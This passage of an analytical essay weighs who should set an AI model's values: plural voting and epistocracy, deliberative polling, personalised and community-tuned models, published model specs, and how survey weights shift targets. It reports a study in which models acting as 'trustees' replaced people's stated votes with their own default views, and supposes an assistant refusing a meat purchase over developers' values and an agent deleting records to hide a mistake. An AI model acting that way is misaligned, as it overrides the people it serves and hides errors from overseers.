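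Mill set several limits on this scheme. Wealth should not earn extra votes, anyone could qualify for them by passing an examination, and the people who held them must never outweigh everyone else combined. The scheme also did not apply to private matters, where people may follow their own opinion however much wiser someone else is. That excludes many questions people ask an assistant, such as whether to change careers or have a child.

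Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, defends a modern version of plural voting in which as many people as possible vote and each vote counts according to the voter's competence. The philosopher Jason Brennan, in the Los Angeles Times (2016), calls systems that weight votes by knowledge *epistocracies*. He argues that voters are ignorant because they have little incentive to study the issues when a single vote almost never decides an election. Survey respondents have even less incentive, since most don't know that a developer might train a model on their answers.

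Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* compares voters to a jury. If jurors ignore the evidence and convict someone, the state should not enforce their verdict, even if it happens to be correct. Governments also impose major decisions by force, so Brennan concludes that citizens have a right to competent voters. This argument is weaker for a chatbot's advice, which users can ignore, than for a model that decides who receives a welfare payment.

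### Estlund's reply

David Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others but denies that this entitles them to rule. A nutritionist, for example, may know what you should eat but has no right to make you eat it. In Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

Brennan replies that an epistocrat need not put experts in charge, only keep incompetent people from ruling others. This may work for elections, but weights have to sum to one, so taking weight from some people gives it to others. If an examination excludes 70% of respondents, each person who passes counts 3.3 times as much as before.

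Estlund also argues in *Why Not Epistocracy?* that giving more votes to the educated part of today's population wouldn't necessarily improve government, though he grants that a population with more education would probably govern itself better. The educated part may also share biases that cancel the benefit of its education. If graduates are disproportionately rich, for example, they may misjudge what poverty is like.

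A developer could correct for this by choosing a sample of graduates that matches the population in income, race and sex. Someone could then object that the sample may still differ from the population in religion, or in prejudices that no survey measures. Estlund thinks a reasonable person may even suspect a bias that nobody has identified, given how privileged groups have ruled in the past. Since he holds that political power must be justifiable to every reasonable person, such a suspicion is enough to defeat the proposal even if it is wrong.

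Ingham and Wiens generalise the worry in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, arguing that selecting voters by observed competence often produces a biased group. *Are there demographic objections to democracy?* distinguishes this worry from the complaint that giving more power to already advantaged groups is unjust in itself, however well they use it.

The standard is demanding, and Brennan accepts it but argues that universal suffrage is a worse injustice. Estlund's argument also doesn't show that everyone should count equally. It applies equally to giving extra votes to rural people or victims of injustice on the grounds that they have special insight, and Estlund explicitly declines to defend equal voting.

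### What a tenfold weight does

If experts are a share *s* of the population and each counts *k* times as much as anyone else, their combined weight is

$$w = \frac{ks}{ks + (1-s)}$$

If experts are 1% of the population and each counts ten times as much as a nonexpert, they hold 0.10/(0.10 + 0.99), or about 9%, of the target. To hold half, which is exactly Mill's limit, each would have to count 99 times as much. The limit therefore hardly restrains a small group, but it restrains a large one much more. If 40% of adults have degrees, each graduate can count at most 1.5 times as much as a nongraduate.

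Pew Research Center surveyed AI experts and the American public in 2024, which gives a real disagreement to work with. According to eWeek, 47% of 1,013 experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among 5,410 US adults, the figures were 11% and 51%. If such experts were 1% of the population, which is far more than they are, the target would change as follows:

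| | Experts' weight | More excited | More concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 1% | 11% | 51% |
| Experts count tenfold | 9% | 14% | 48% |
| Experts count 99-fold | 50% | 29% | 33% |

The experts surely know more about how AI works, but many of them also have careers that depend on it. Estlund worries about this kind of shared bias, and the survey provides no way to separate its effect on their answers from the effect of their knowledge.

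Extra weight is also an inefficient way to remove errors. In the food example, suppose no expert believes that modified food alters people's genes. Counting each expert ten times reduces the share of answers that rest on this belief only from 30% to about 27%. If experts hold half the total weight, the share is still 15%.

### Correcting facts, excluding answers and counting values

Experts can do better by telling people that their genes are safe. If two thirds of the misinformed respondents then drop their support for a ban, total support falls from 40% to 20%. The people who object to seed patents keep their view and their full weight, because biology has no bearing on their objection.

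The best arguments for expertise support this role. Turner, in *What justifies electoral voice?*, suggests that Mill thought people vote both to communicate their interests and perspective, which takes no special competence, and to judge the common good, which does. A survey answer mixes the two, and correcting a factual premise improves the respondent's judgment without excluding their interests.

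*Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority is justified only if it compensates for other people's unreliability and obeying the expert doesn't raise very similar problems. Geneticists meet this condition fairly well, since outsiders can check whether their predictions come true. Outsiders can't check a moral philosopher's view of seed patents this way, so choosing the right philosopher to follow may be as hard as answering the moral question directly.

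A developer can also estimate informed opinion statistically. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The Case for Modelled Democracy*, builds on work by the political scientist Scott Althaus. Researchers ask people for their policy preferences, their demographic details and the answers to a short test of political knowledge. They then fit a regression, which in its simplest form is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,k + c \cdot d$$

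where *p* is the probability that a person supports the policy, *k* is the person's test score and *d* stands for details such as income, religion and party. Finally, they set everyone's *k* to the maximum, leave *d* alone and average the new probabilities. Each person still counts once.

Althaus found an average shift of 6.5 percentage points in collective opinion. Ahlstrom-Vij applied the method to 2,194 Britons, using six knowledge questions, and estimated that support for remaining in the European Union would have risen from 49.4% to 54.5%. Brennan proposes much the same method, which he calls a "simulated oracle", and counts it as a form of epistocracy. Ahlstrom-Vij disputes that classification.

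One weakness of the method is that people who know who leads the House of Commons may know nothing about trade, although Ahlstrom-Vij argues that the two kinds of knowledge tend to go together. Another is that people who follow politics may differ from their neighbours in ways the regression leaves out. The regression would then attribute those differences to knowledge, and the coefficient *b* would reintroduce Estlund's hidden biases.

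Experts can also rule answers out. Sorensen and colleagues propose a window of reasonable answers as a remedy for harmful opinions. They suggest that polling could set this window, but they also consider using expert annotators, though they expect that to be hard to scale. A developer could thus give every citizen equal weight and still let a few annotators decide which answers may appear.

Letting experts exclude answers gives them more power than counting them tenfold. If experts are 1% of the population, counting them tenfold moves the target by at most 8 points, even if they share no answers with anyone else. Removing an answer that 40% of people give, and rescaling the rest, moves it by 40 points. In the food example, excluding the answer would also remove the people who gave it because they object to seed patents, although the error was only in other people's reasons.

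Brennan's competence principle judges how people reached a decision, regardless of what they decided, so it does not justify such a window. Preventing serious harm is a better justification. Toxicologists can say which dose of a drug would kill someone, and a model should not recommend that dose however many people think it safe. But how much risk an adult may choose to take is a value question, and toxicologists have no special authority over it.

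Giving more weight to experts' own values has the least support. It depends on Mill's claim that educated people judge better even when everyone has the same facts, and both of Estlund's objections apply to it directly.

### A model as trustee

A developer might ask a language model to work out what people would want if they thought harder about their interests. Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025) tested this idea in *From Delegates to Trustees*. A delegate votes as the people it represents would vote, while a trustee votes for what it judges to be good for them.

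They used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, and four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded, to cast votes for them. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they scored the consequences of a yes and a no vote for that person from 0 to 100. In one version, they did so for each of six five-year periods, and the trustee chose the vote with the higher total:

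$$U(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t u_t$$

Here *u<sub>t</sub>* is the score for period *t*. With *α* close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. Another version used one short-term and one long-term score.

On five policies with an expert consensus, trustees that emphasised the long term generally moved toward the experts' view. Average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to almost 100%. But the smallest OpenAI model moved slightly away from the consensus on average, and its answers about tariffs and genetically modified food were erratic.

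On ten contested policies, such as immigration and abortion, the trustees moved toward whatever the model favoured when it had no voter to represent:

| Votes on contested policies that matched the model's default | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles, all models | 19% | 62% |
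| Democratic profiles, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Profiles with incomes under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Profiles with incomes over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Most of the change was among Republicans and people with low incomes, whose stated views the trustees overrode most often.

The good result and the bad one may both come from models moving toward their default answers. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, every model's default already agreed with the experts on all five consensus policies, so a trustee that moved toward its default would also have moved toward the experts. The experiment therefore cannot show that reasoning about people's long-term interests leads to the truth. It also had no real voters and gave no extra weight to experts' values. But it is good evidence that a developer who lets a model "inform"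 the public's answers may replace many of them with the model's own.

Even the consensus policies mix facts with values. Scientists can establish that vaccines are safe, but whether schools should turn away unvaccinated children also depends on how much parents' freedom matters.

### Expert or democratic grounds

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine whether democratic approaches to AI values are better justified than expert ones. Showing that certain values were correct would justify building them into AI. Nobody can show this, because reasonable people disagree about values and about whether correct ones exist. Supporters of democratic approaches hope to justify the choice of values by giving everyone affected a say instead.

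One democratic argument is that people know best what is good for them and that experts may have biases. Steingrüber and Baum find this plausible but incomplete, because democrats would have to estimate the size of those biases and show that public decisions avoid them.

The argument Steingrüber and Baum take most seriously is about coercion. If an assistant refuses to buy meat because its developers disapprove, it subjects the user to the developers' values. Steingrüber and Baum say this argument favours democracy over experts only if a model's values can coerce its users, this coercion would be unjustified, a democratic procedure would justify it, and experts have no way to prevent it.

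They find difficulties with all four. A user who can easily switch to another assistant is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket who can shop elsewhere. Expert weighting is thus easier to defend in a market with several differently trained models than for a single model that everyone must use. Democratic procedures may also produce only the principles that everyone accepts, which are too few to guide a model. A distributional target avoids this difficulty because it does not require people to agree.

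Experts can deal with moral uncertainty by assigning a probability to each moral theory, multiplying it by how good an action is under that theory, adding up the results, and choosing the action with the highest total. But this method yields one best action per question, so it supports a point target. Someone also still has to assign the probabilities.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that some mixture of expert and public input may work best. One of their suggestions is that the public identifies the reasons relevant to a question and experts add any it missed. If the public also decides how much each reason matters, this is close to correcting factual errors while weighting everyone equally. Their analysis doesn't clearly favor the democratic approach, but it also gives no positive reason to count experts' values ten times as much as other people's.

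### Do ethicists judge better?

The case for extra weight would be stronger if people who study ethics for a living made better moral judgments. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested part of this in experiments published in 2012 and 2015. They gave professional philosophers and other academics moral dilemmas in different orders. Some of the dilemmas involved sacrificing one person to save several. The order should make no difference, but it changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. In the later study, neither time to reflect nor self-reported expertise on the issue reduced the effect.

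These experiments test quick verdicts on artificial cases, so ethicists may still be better at spotting a bad argument or a forgotten consideration. That skill would qualify them to brief the public, but it would not show that their final verdicts deserve more weight. Ethicists also disagree on those verdicts. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, roughly a third favoured each of the three main families of moral theory, which judge actions by their consequences, by duties or by what a virtuous person would do.

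### Informed answers from ordinary people

Deliberation lets experts inform the public without outvoting it. In a deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people reads balanced briefings, discusses them in small groups, questions experts and then answers a survey in private. Each participant's answers count equally. In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer on most of the proposals where they had been furthest apart.

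Ahlstrom-Vij, following Althaus, objects that a few days of good information cannot give people the habits of thought that well-informed citizens develop over years. This is probably true, but a participant doesn't need years to learn that eating genetically modified food doesn't change their genes. A more serious problem is that moderators, briefing writers and invited experts can steer the result, so the organisers should publish the materials and let people from opposing sides review them.

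*New paper on aligning AI with human values* describes a process that identifies expertise through participants' own judgments. A language model interviews people about the values behind their answers, and participants then judge which values are wiser in a given situation. In a trial with 500 Americans, values from people with relevant experience often ranked at the top, such as those of women who had sought advice about abortion, though nobody had defined these women as experts in advance. Estlund's argument would count against a developer who gave them extra weight from the start, but it is weaker when other participants hear their reasons and choose to defer to them.

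According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have both started public deliberation processes, but neither has fully built the results into its models, which still follow policies that the companies write.

Deliberation is too slow for the thousands of questions a model has to answer. A developer could use ordinary surveys for most of them and apply Ahlstrom-Vij's regression to find the ones on which informed and uninformed people with similar backgrounds differ most. A weekend with experts is most likely to change the target on those questions.

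## Doing without a single reference population

A developer who surveys a nation, the whole world or a panel briefed by experts gets one set of shares for every user. Some researchers think looking for a single set is a mistake. They would rather let each user or community set the values, present the reasonable views without saying how common each one is, or train the model on stated principles.

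### Values set by each user

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on combined preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, the model learns to be direct with everyone. On ten independent questions that each split 60/40, only 0.6% of people are in the majority every time. Sampling answers in proportion to how many people prefer them would not help, because on each question a user would get the answer they prefer only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

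A steerable model instead tailors its answer to information about the person asking. On income inequality, it might give arguments for a higher minimum wage to a user whose top priority is workers' bargaining power, and for lower taxes to one whose top priority is economic freedom. The developer can add the user's preferences to the prompt or train a small set of extra parameters for each user. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over unpersonalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks, but these results are little evidence of how well personalisation works on contested moral questions.

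If a model answers each user according to that user's values, nobody has to weigh one user's values against another's. The frequency of an answer across all conversations is still an average of users' views, weighted by how often each user asks. But these weights matter less than the weights in a distributional target, because each user gets answers that reflect their own values.

Gârbacea acknowledges that personalised models could trap users in their current values by telling them what they already believe, and wants the models to keep presenting opposing views. Models trained on combined preferences may instead push users towards neutrality. In research that Gârbacea cites, the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after people had used a model extensively.

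A larger gap in the proposal is that it doesn't cover users who set nothing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the model's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference, and someone has to choose that guess. Suppose 90% of users never change the default. If the two candidates are distributions 0.17 apart, as in the city example, the choice between them changes about 15 in every 100 answers. If they are two different fixed answers, it changes 90. Defaults are also rarely neutral. According to *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), ordinary models giving career advice or responding to social dilemmas often take a moral stance that may not fit the user.

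Users may find it hard to move a model away from its default. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that training a model toward one viewpoint reduced its ability to adopt others on request. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) found that reward models, which score responses during training, gave higher scores to secular values and to verbose, confident language. Its user profiles came from the World Values Survey, so a developer who relied on them could still fail communities whose values the survey doesn't cover.

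A model can also infer a profile from past conversations, so fewer users get the default. But *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) warns that nobody explicitly writes an inferred profile, so nobody is clearly responsible for it, and the user may be unable to inspect it. For an AI tutor, the same paper lists guardians, schools, providers and regulators as candidates to set the default, and a ten-year-old would have difficulty objecting to the choice any of them made.

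### Values set by communities

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, are more concerned with power than with satisfying users. They argue that a few companies decide which views their models spread, and that the models then make those views seem normal. Surveying more people doesn't change this if the company still decides what to do with the answers. They say, for example, that Anthropic consulted about 1,000 Americans on principles for its models and then adopted only one of the principles participants had voted for.

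They would transfer control to communities where the use allows it. Their example is video games, where studios often portray minorities through stereotypes. A community would train a LoRA matrix, a small set of adjustments that a developer can store separately and apply to a shared model. The community would license this matrix to studios and could withdraw the licence if it found a story disrespectful. If asked a contested question, a character from that community would then answer from a perspective the community had approved.

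Communities wouldn't need to agree with one another, so there would be no need for weights between them. If some bankers dislike how other bankers have trained the model, they can form "bankers for Bitcoin" and train their own. This gives bankers a second model but no extra influence over anyone else, whereas a country that splits in two gains influence if all countries are weighted equally.

The choice of population arises again within each community. Catholics disagree about contraception, so whoever trains a Catholic model must decide which Catholics to ask and whether the majority speaks for the rest. Dissenters can leave only if they have the money and skill to train their own model. Peter and Devlin also warn against combining an "elderly" matrix with a "working class" one to portray people who are both, since this could become an excuse for not asking them. Some communities advocate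 violence, so a studio would still need to moderate what the models produce.

### A range of views without frequencies

Another approach, Overton pluralism, gives every user the same overview. If a user asked about car-free streets, the model would explain the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions, and for keeping current access, without saying which is most popular. Chatbots already partly do this, since their longer answers typically include a few perspectives, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

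Peter and Devlin recommend the approach for applications that advise voters. They reject personalised voting advice because it could deepen polarisation, and they want consistent responses for all voters.

Leaving out frequencies makes the answer much less sensitive to the weights. In the city example, all three options have more than 20% support whether residents or districts are weighted equally, so a model that includes every view above 20% gives the same answer either way. With a threshold of 24%, weighting residents equally removes "keep current access", while weighting districts equally removes "expand with exemptions". The weights therefore affect only whether views near the threshold appear.

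Support also has to be measured within some group of people. A view held by 90% of Icelanders and nobody else has about 0.0045% support worldwide, too little to meet any workable threshold. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) suggests producing a range by prompting a model with the value perspectives that occur frequently in its training data. A developer who does this is using the people who labelled the data as the reference population.

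The developer could instead admit views for the quality of their reasons, which would exclude popular falsehoods and include rare but well-argued positions. Someone must then judge the reasons. Wu and Bodhwani propose evaluating a range by two fractions:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|} \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

Here *O<sub>H</sub>* is the set of views that people support or find defensible, and *O<sub>M</sub>* is the set that the model gives. If *O<sub>H</sub>* has four views and the model gives five, three of which are in *O<sub>H</sub>*, coverage is 75% and validity is 60%. Both measures depend on *O<sub>H</sub>*, and Wu and Bodhwani note that what it contains depends on who proposed the views and who judged them.

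For voter advice, Peter and Devlin would let democratic institutions, trusted third parties or a consortium of political parties choose the sources. A consortium has an interest in leaving out views that no established party holds. Peter and Devlin also suggest that agreement among parties could affect how much weight each view gets in the answer, which would bring back weighting by frequency.

### Stated principles

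OpenAI's Model Spec is the most developed example of training on principles. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced in October 2026 that OpenAI had reorganised the document around underlying values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The model should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. On income inequality, it would presumably explain the options and the evidence, and argue for one option only on request.

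This approach needs no survey or weights, and it limits how far the model may act on its own idea of the good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning against a model "that privately decides what someone 'really' wants, or what future society should choose". The model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat that prediction as the user's decision.

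Adopting principles like these still means prioritizing some values over others. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking for an ethical justification. That puts the user's freedom ahead of public health, and many people would object. OpenAI says openly that it values autonomy and intellectual freedom.

Someone also has to write the principles. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Spec, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company takes public feedback, including through its collective alignment survey, but the public does not vote on the result. Other authors choose differently, and Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue.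 He also objects that OpenAI retired much of its guidance on loving humanity as if it were a matter of style.

A developer could go further and train a model on an ethical view because they believe it is correct. Someone convinced that the right action is whatever produces the most welfare would consider polls as irrelevant to ethics as they are to arithmetic. A model trained on such a view could have condemned slavery in 1700, whatever the public thought. This removes the reference population more completely than any other proposal. The developer still has to decide whether animals and future people count, but that decision concerns their interests rather than their opinions, and the developer can use the theory of welfare to give reasons for it.

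A developer that relies on its own ethical view faces the problem that Steingrüber and Baum raise about experts, which is that nobody can show other reasonable people which view is correct. OpenAI says that if it trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Disagreement doesn't prove that every ethical view is wrong, but a mistaken developer would impose its mistake on everyone and couldn't say in its defense that the public shared it.

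### People who chose nothing

Gârbacea argues that style and format should adapt freely to the user, that value-laden topics need safeguards, and that factual accuracy and the handling of content that could harm third parties must stay the same for everyone. The case for personalisation is therefore strongest for style and format, but most questions for which people propose a distributional target fall outside that category.

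The limit on harm to others matters more when models act as agents. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to negotiate a lease. The landlord's profile sets the agent's values, but the tenant, who had no say in them, has to live with the result. A rule about how far such an agent may exploit a tenant's ignorance has to apply to all landlords. Tenants have as good a claim as landlords to help write that rule, so the relevant population is again everyone affected.

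Gârbacea would set these limits through transparent deliberation and processes that people can challenge, as societies do with laws. Someone must then decide who deliberates. People also disagree about when a choice affects others. A parent who asks whether to vaccinate a child is asking about the family's health, but the answer also affects the child's classmates.

The Model Spec has the same problem. Mowshowitz reports that the October revision moved the principle "control and communicate side effects" from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. Some side effects fall on other people, who have no say when a user waives the principle. The change may matter little in practice, since the Spec's firm safety limits still apply.

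### Whether the remaining choices matter less

Defenders of these approaches can accept that choices remain but reply that less depends on them. An adult who dislikes a default can change it with a one-sentence instruction, whereas users can't change the weights in a distribution. OpenAI also tries to have few rules that nobody can override.

The remaining choices may also be easier to contest. OpenAI argues that a published specification helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or intended. If the model lectures a user about tobacco before helping, that one conversation is evidence of a breach. With a distributional target, a user would need about 300 conversations to tell with reasonable confidence that the model gives an answer 15% of the time when it should give it 10%. Auditors can run such a test, but few users will.

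This reply is strong for adults who know they can change the settings, but weaker for pupils, employees whose company has fixed the settings, and tenants on the other side of the negotiation. These people can't avoid the developer's choice of default or rule any more easily than they could avoid a choice of weights.

### Which uses suit a distribution

A distributional target is best suited to simulating surveys. A campaign that wants to pilot a question for Ohio voters needs the share of Ohio voters who would give each answer, so the purpose determines the population. The aim is to predict opinions, and nobody has to follow the model's answers. Peter and Devlin, who consider a distribution unsuitable for both of their examples, concede that one may work for political simulations.

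A distributional target works badly for advice. Suppose three parties have 45%, 35% and 20% of the vote. If a voter-advice application sampled its recommendations from these shares regardless of who was asking, it would recommend a party other than the user's own nearly two thirds of the time. Population shares are more useful as information. A model can report that 55% of American adults in a named survey favour a higher minimum wage, and the user can decide how much that matters. The user can also see which population the figure describes, and ask about another if that one seems wrong.

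Sampling makes more sense when a user wants one suggestion and has no preference, such as when a novelist asks what passers-by in a scene think about a new tax. A fixed answer would put the same opinion into thousands of novels. Each character still needs a consistent perspective, but the mix of opinions in the crowd can match that of a population.

Autonomous action suits a distribution least. An agent that sampled its values could approve one benefit claim and reject an identical one. Repetition also makes rare choices almost certain. If a share *p* of the population would take some action, and the agent faces *n* independent decisions of that kind, the probability that it takes the action at least once is

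$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 1% of people would delete a client's records to hide a mistake, an agent that samples from the population has a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 500 opportunities. The public can still help decide the rule on deleting records, but the agent has to follow the same rule every time.

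## How much the choice of population and weights changes the target

The choice of population and weights matters little in practice if all defensible options give nearly the same distribution. A developer can check whether they do by using surveys in which people in many countries answer the same question.

Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report how adults in 25 countries felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the United States, 50% were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. Combining each country's answers with UN population estimates for 2025 gives three candidates for a 25-country target, with weights proportional to population, proportional to its square root, or equal for every country:

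| | By person | Square root | By country |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 15% | 15% | 16% |
| More concerned than excited | 29% | 33% | 35% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 41% | 43% | 43% |
| No answer | 14% | 9% | 6% |

The total variation distance between the person-weighted and country-weighted targets is 0.08. The square-root target is 0.05 from the person-weighted target and 0.03 from the country-weighted one. Much of the difference comes from India, which has 41% of the 25 countries' people and where 26% of respondents gave no answer. Excluding nonanswers in every country reduces the largest distance to about 0.03. A model that always gave the most common answer would choose "equally concerned and excited" under all three weighting rules.

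Moral questions from the same round of surveys give a different result. Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026), in *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, list the share of adults in each country who call nine behaviours morally unacceptable. Three of them show how much the effect of weights can vary:

| Morally unacceptable | Range across countries | By person | Square root | By country | Distance, person to country |
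|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married people having an affair | 53–92% | 78% | 77% | 75% | 0.03 |
| Homosexuality | 5–96% | 52% | 43% | 35% | 0.17 |
| Drinking alcohol | 7–83% | 52% | 39% | 30% | 0.22 |

These distances treat "morally acceptable" and "not a moral issue" as one answer, so the full distributions may be further apart. If a model samples its answers from the target distribution, switching from headcounts to equal country weights would change at least 22 in every 100 of its answers about drinking. A model that always gave the majority answer on whether a behaviour was unacceptable would reverse its answer on both drinking and homosexuality. By comparison, adding nonvoters to the American electorate moved the 2024 presidential distribution by 5 points.

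### When weights matter

Countries disagree over a wider range about homosexuality than about drinking, yet the weights matter more for drinking. The reason is that weights change a target only if the groups that gain weight think differently from the groups that lose it. For a question with two answers, the change in the target is

$$\Delta = m \, (p_{\text{gain}} - p_{\text{lose}})$$

Here *m* is the fraction of the total weight that moves between groups. The other two terms are the average support among the groups that gain weight and the average among those that lose it, with each group counted in proportion to its gain or loss.

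Switching from equal country weights to weighting countries by population moves 51% of the weight. India gains 37 percentage points, and the United States, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil gain the rest. Disapproval of drinking averages 67% in the countries that gain weight and 23% in those that lose it, a 44-point gap, so the target moves by 0.51 × 44, or about 22 points. For affairs, the averages are 80% and 73%, so the target moves by only about 3 points.

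A single country can account for most of the difference between the two rules. Removing India reduces it from 22 points to 8 on drinking, but only from 17 to 13 on homosexuality. The result on drinking therefore depends heavily on how well one survey measured Indian opinion.

China is missing from all of these figures because Pew did not survey it in this round. With 1.4 billion people, it would make up 28% of a headcount target if it were added. The overall share who call drinking unacceptable could then be from 38% to 66%, depending on what Chinese adults think. With equal country weights, the range would be only 29% to 33%. Weighting by person is easier to defend in principle, but it makes the target much more sensitive to gaps in the data.

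The same arithmetic applies within a country. In Greece, 40% of men and 20% of women call homosexuality morally unacceptable. If men make up 60% of a sample and the developer reweights them to half, the target falls from 32% to 30%. In Canada, 15% of Catholics and 16% of Protestants object to divorce, so reweighting those two groups could move their combined answer by at most one point. A developer can use such comparisons to find the questions where weights need the most care.

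### The cost in precision

Unequal weights also make a survey less precise, because a few people's answers count for a lot. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight on respondent *i*'s answer. The result is roughly the number of equally weighted respondents who would give the same precision, assuming that answers vary about as much in every group.

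Suppose a developer surveys 1,000 people, of whom 10 are experts, and counts each expert ten times. The effective sample size is 1,090²/1,990, or about 600. If each expert counts 99 times, it falls to about 40, because half the total weight is now on ten people's answers. The margin of error is then about 16 points, compared with 3 points without weighting. Interviewing more experts would fix this but would cost more.

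The loss of precision matters less for the 25-country target. Pew interviewed about 1,200 people per country outside the United States. If every country had exactly 1,200, the total of 30,000 would have an effective size of 30,000 under equal country weights, about 19,000 under square-root weights and about 6,200 under headcounts. The margins of error would be about 0.6, 0.7 and 1.2 points, before allowing for survey weights within each country. Because the choice of rule can move an answer by 22 points, a loss of this size is no reason to avoid headcounts.

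Weighting survey respondents within a country also makes estimates less precise. Poushter and colleagues give a margin of error of 1.6 points for their 5,023 American respondents, which is about what they would get from 3,750 equally weighted respondents.

### Errors that cancel under one set of weights

A developer may later want to know what a model trained on one set of weights would do under another, and matching the combined distribution is not enough to predict that. Wu and Bodhwani's model swaps the opinions of two equal groups, 80% and 20% in favour, but still matches the 50% total because the errors cancel under equal weights. If the first group instead gets 70% of the weight, real support is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, while the model's estimates for the two groups combine to 38%.

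Wu and Bodhwani offer the example only as a mathematical possibility. Wu and colleagues looked for the problem in practice by comparing their predictions with individual survey records, grouped by characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion. The average Jensen–Shannon distance was 0.21 for whole countries and 0.27 for the groups within them. Questions with accurate country estimates also tended to have accurate group estimates, with a correlation of 0.80. This suggests that some errors cancelled in the country totals, but that cancellation was not the main reason the totals were accurate.

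### Whose opinions models match

Even a model that wasn't trained to match a stated population resembles some publics more than others. In an early test, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with 60 demographic groups using OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from Pew's American surveys. On most topics, the models were about as far from the American public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Newer models trained with human feedback did worse than older ones trained without it, and one gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. All nine models are now obsolete, but the test established the practice of comparing models with whole distributions.

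*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* extends the comparison to 66 countries and regions, using 144 questions from the World Values Survey. It scores eight models on how well they match each population, from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 with the United States but 0.79 with Egypt and Myanmar. On a question with four ordered options, a score of 0.79 means the model's answers are off by roughly 0.6 of a step on average.

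The same study compares how well the model matches each country's opinions with how well average human opinion matches them. DeepSeek-R1 was the worse match for most countries. But average human opinion depends on the weights used, so different weights could change which countries seem poorly represented.

Prompting in a country's own language improved the match in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the eight models' average score rose from 0.81 with an English prompt to 0.84 with a Chinese one. It reached 0.88 when the Chinese prompt also included an instruction to answer as a Chinese person and five real distributions of Chinese answers. Durmus and colleagues found no benefit from translating questions into Russian. They read the probabilities that one older model assigned to each option, whereas the newer study used percentages that the models wrote out, so the difference in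 method may explain the conflict.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 also matched answers from 2017–2022 better than answers from 2005–2009 or 2010–2014. The comparison covers only countries whose answers the models matched about as well as average human opinion did, so the pattern might not hold elsewhere. If it does, models can end up closer to newer opinions even when nobody has chosen a reference date.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that models given ordinary preference training were mostly no more accurate at simulating countries' values than the models they started from, and rarely more equally accurate across countries. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that how well a reward model matched people's opinions depended more on which reward model was used than on which demographic group it was compared with. A developer could therefore choose a population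 carefully and then undo much of that work by picking a reward model for convenience.

### Estimating the opinions of people nobody surveyed

Neither the Pew surveys nor the World Values Survey covers every country, and no survey includes every question. Someone who wants a worldwide target has to estimate the missing answers.

Wu and colleagues' method of simulating demographic groups doesn't need survey answers from the country being simulated, so a developer could use it where no survey exists. For each question, a language model picks the relevant characteristics, such as religion or education, and writes several different perspectives for each group. In one test, allowing only one perspective per group raised the error for whole countries from 0.21 to 0.31.

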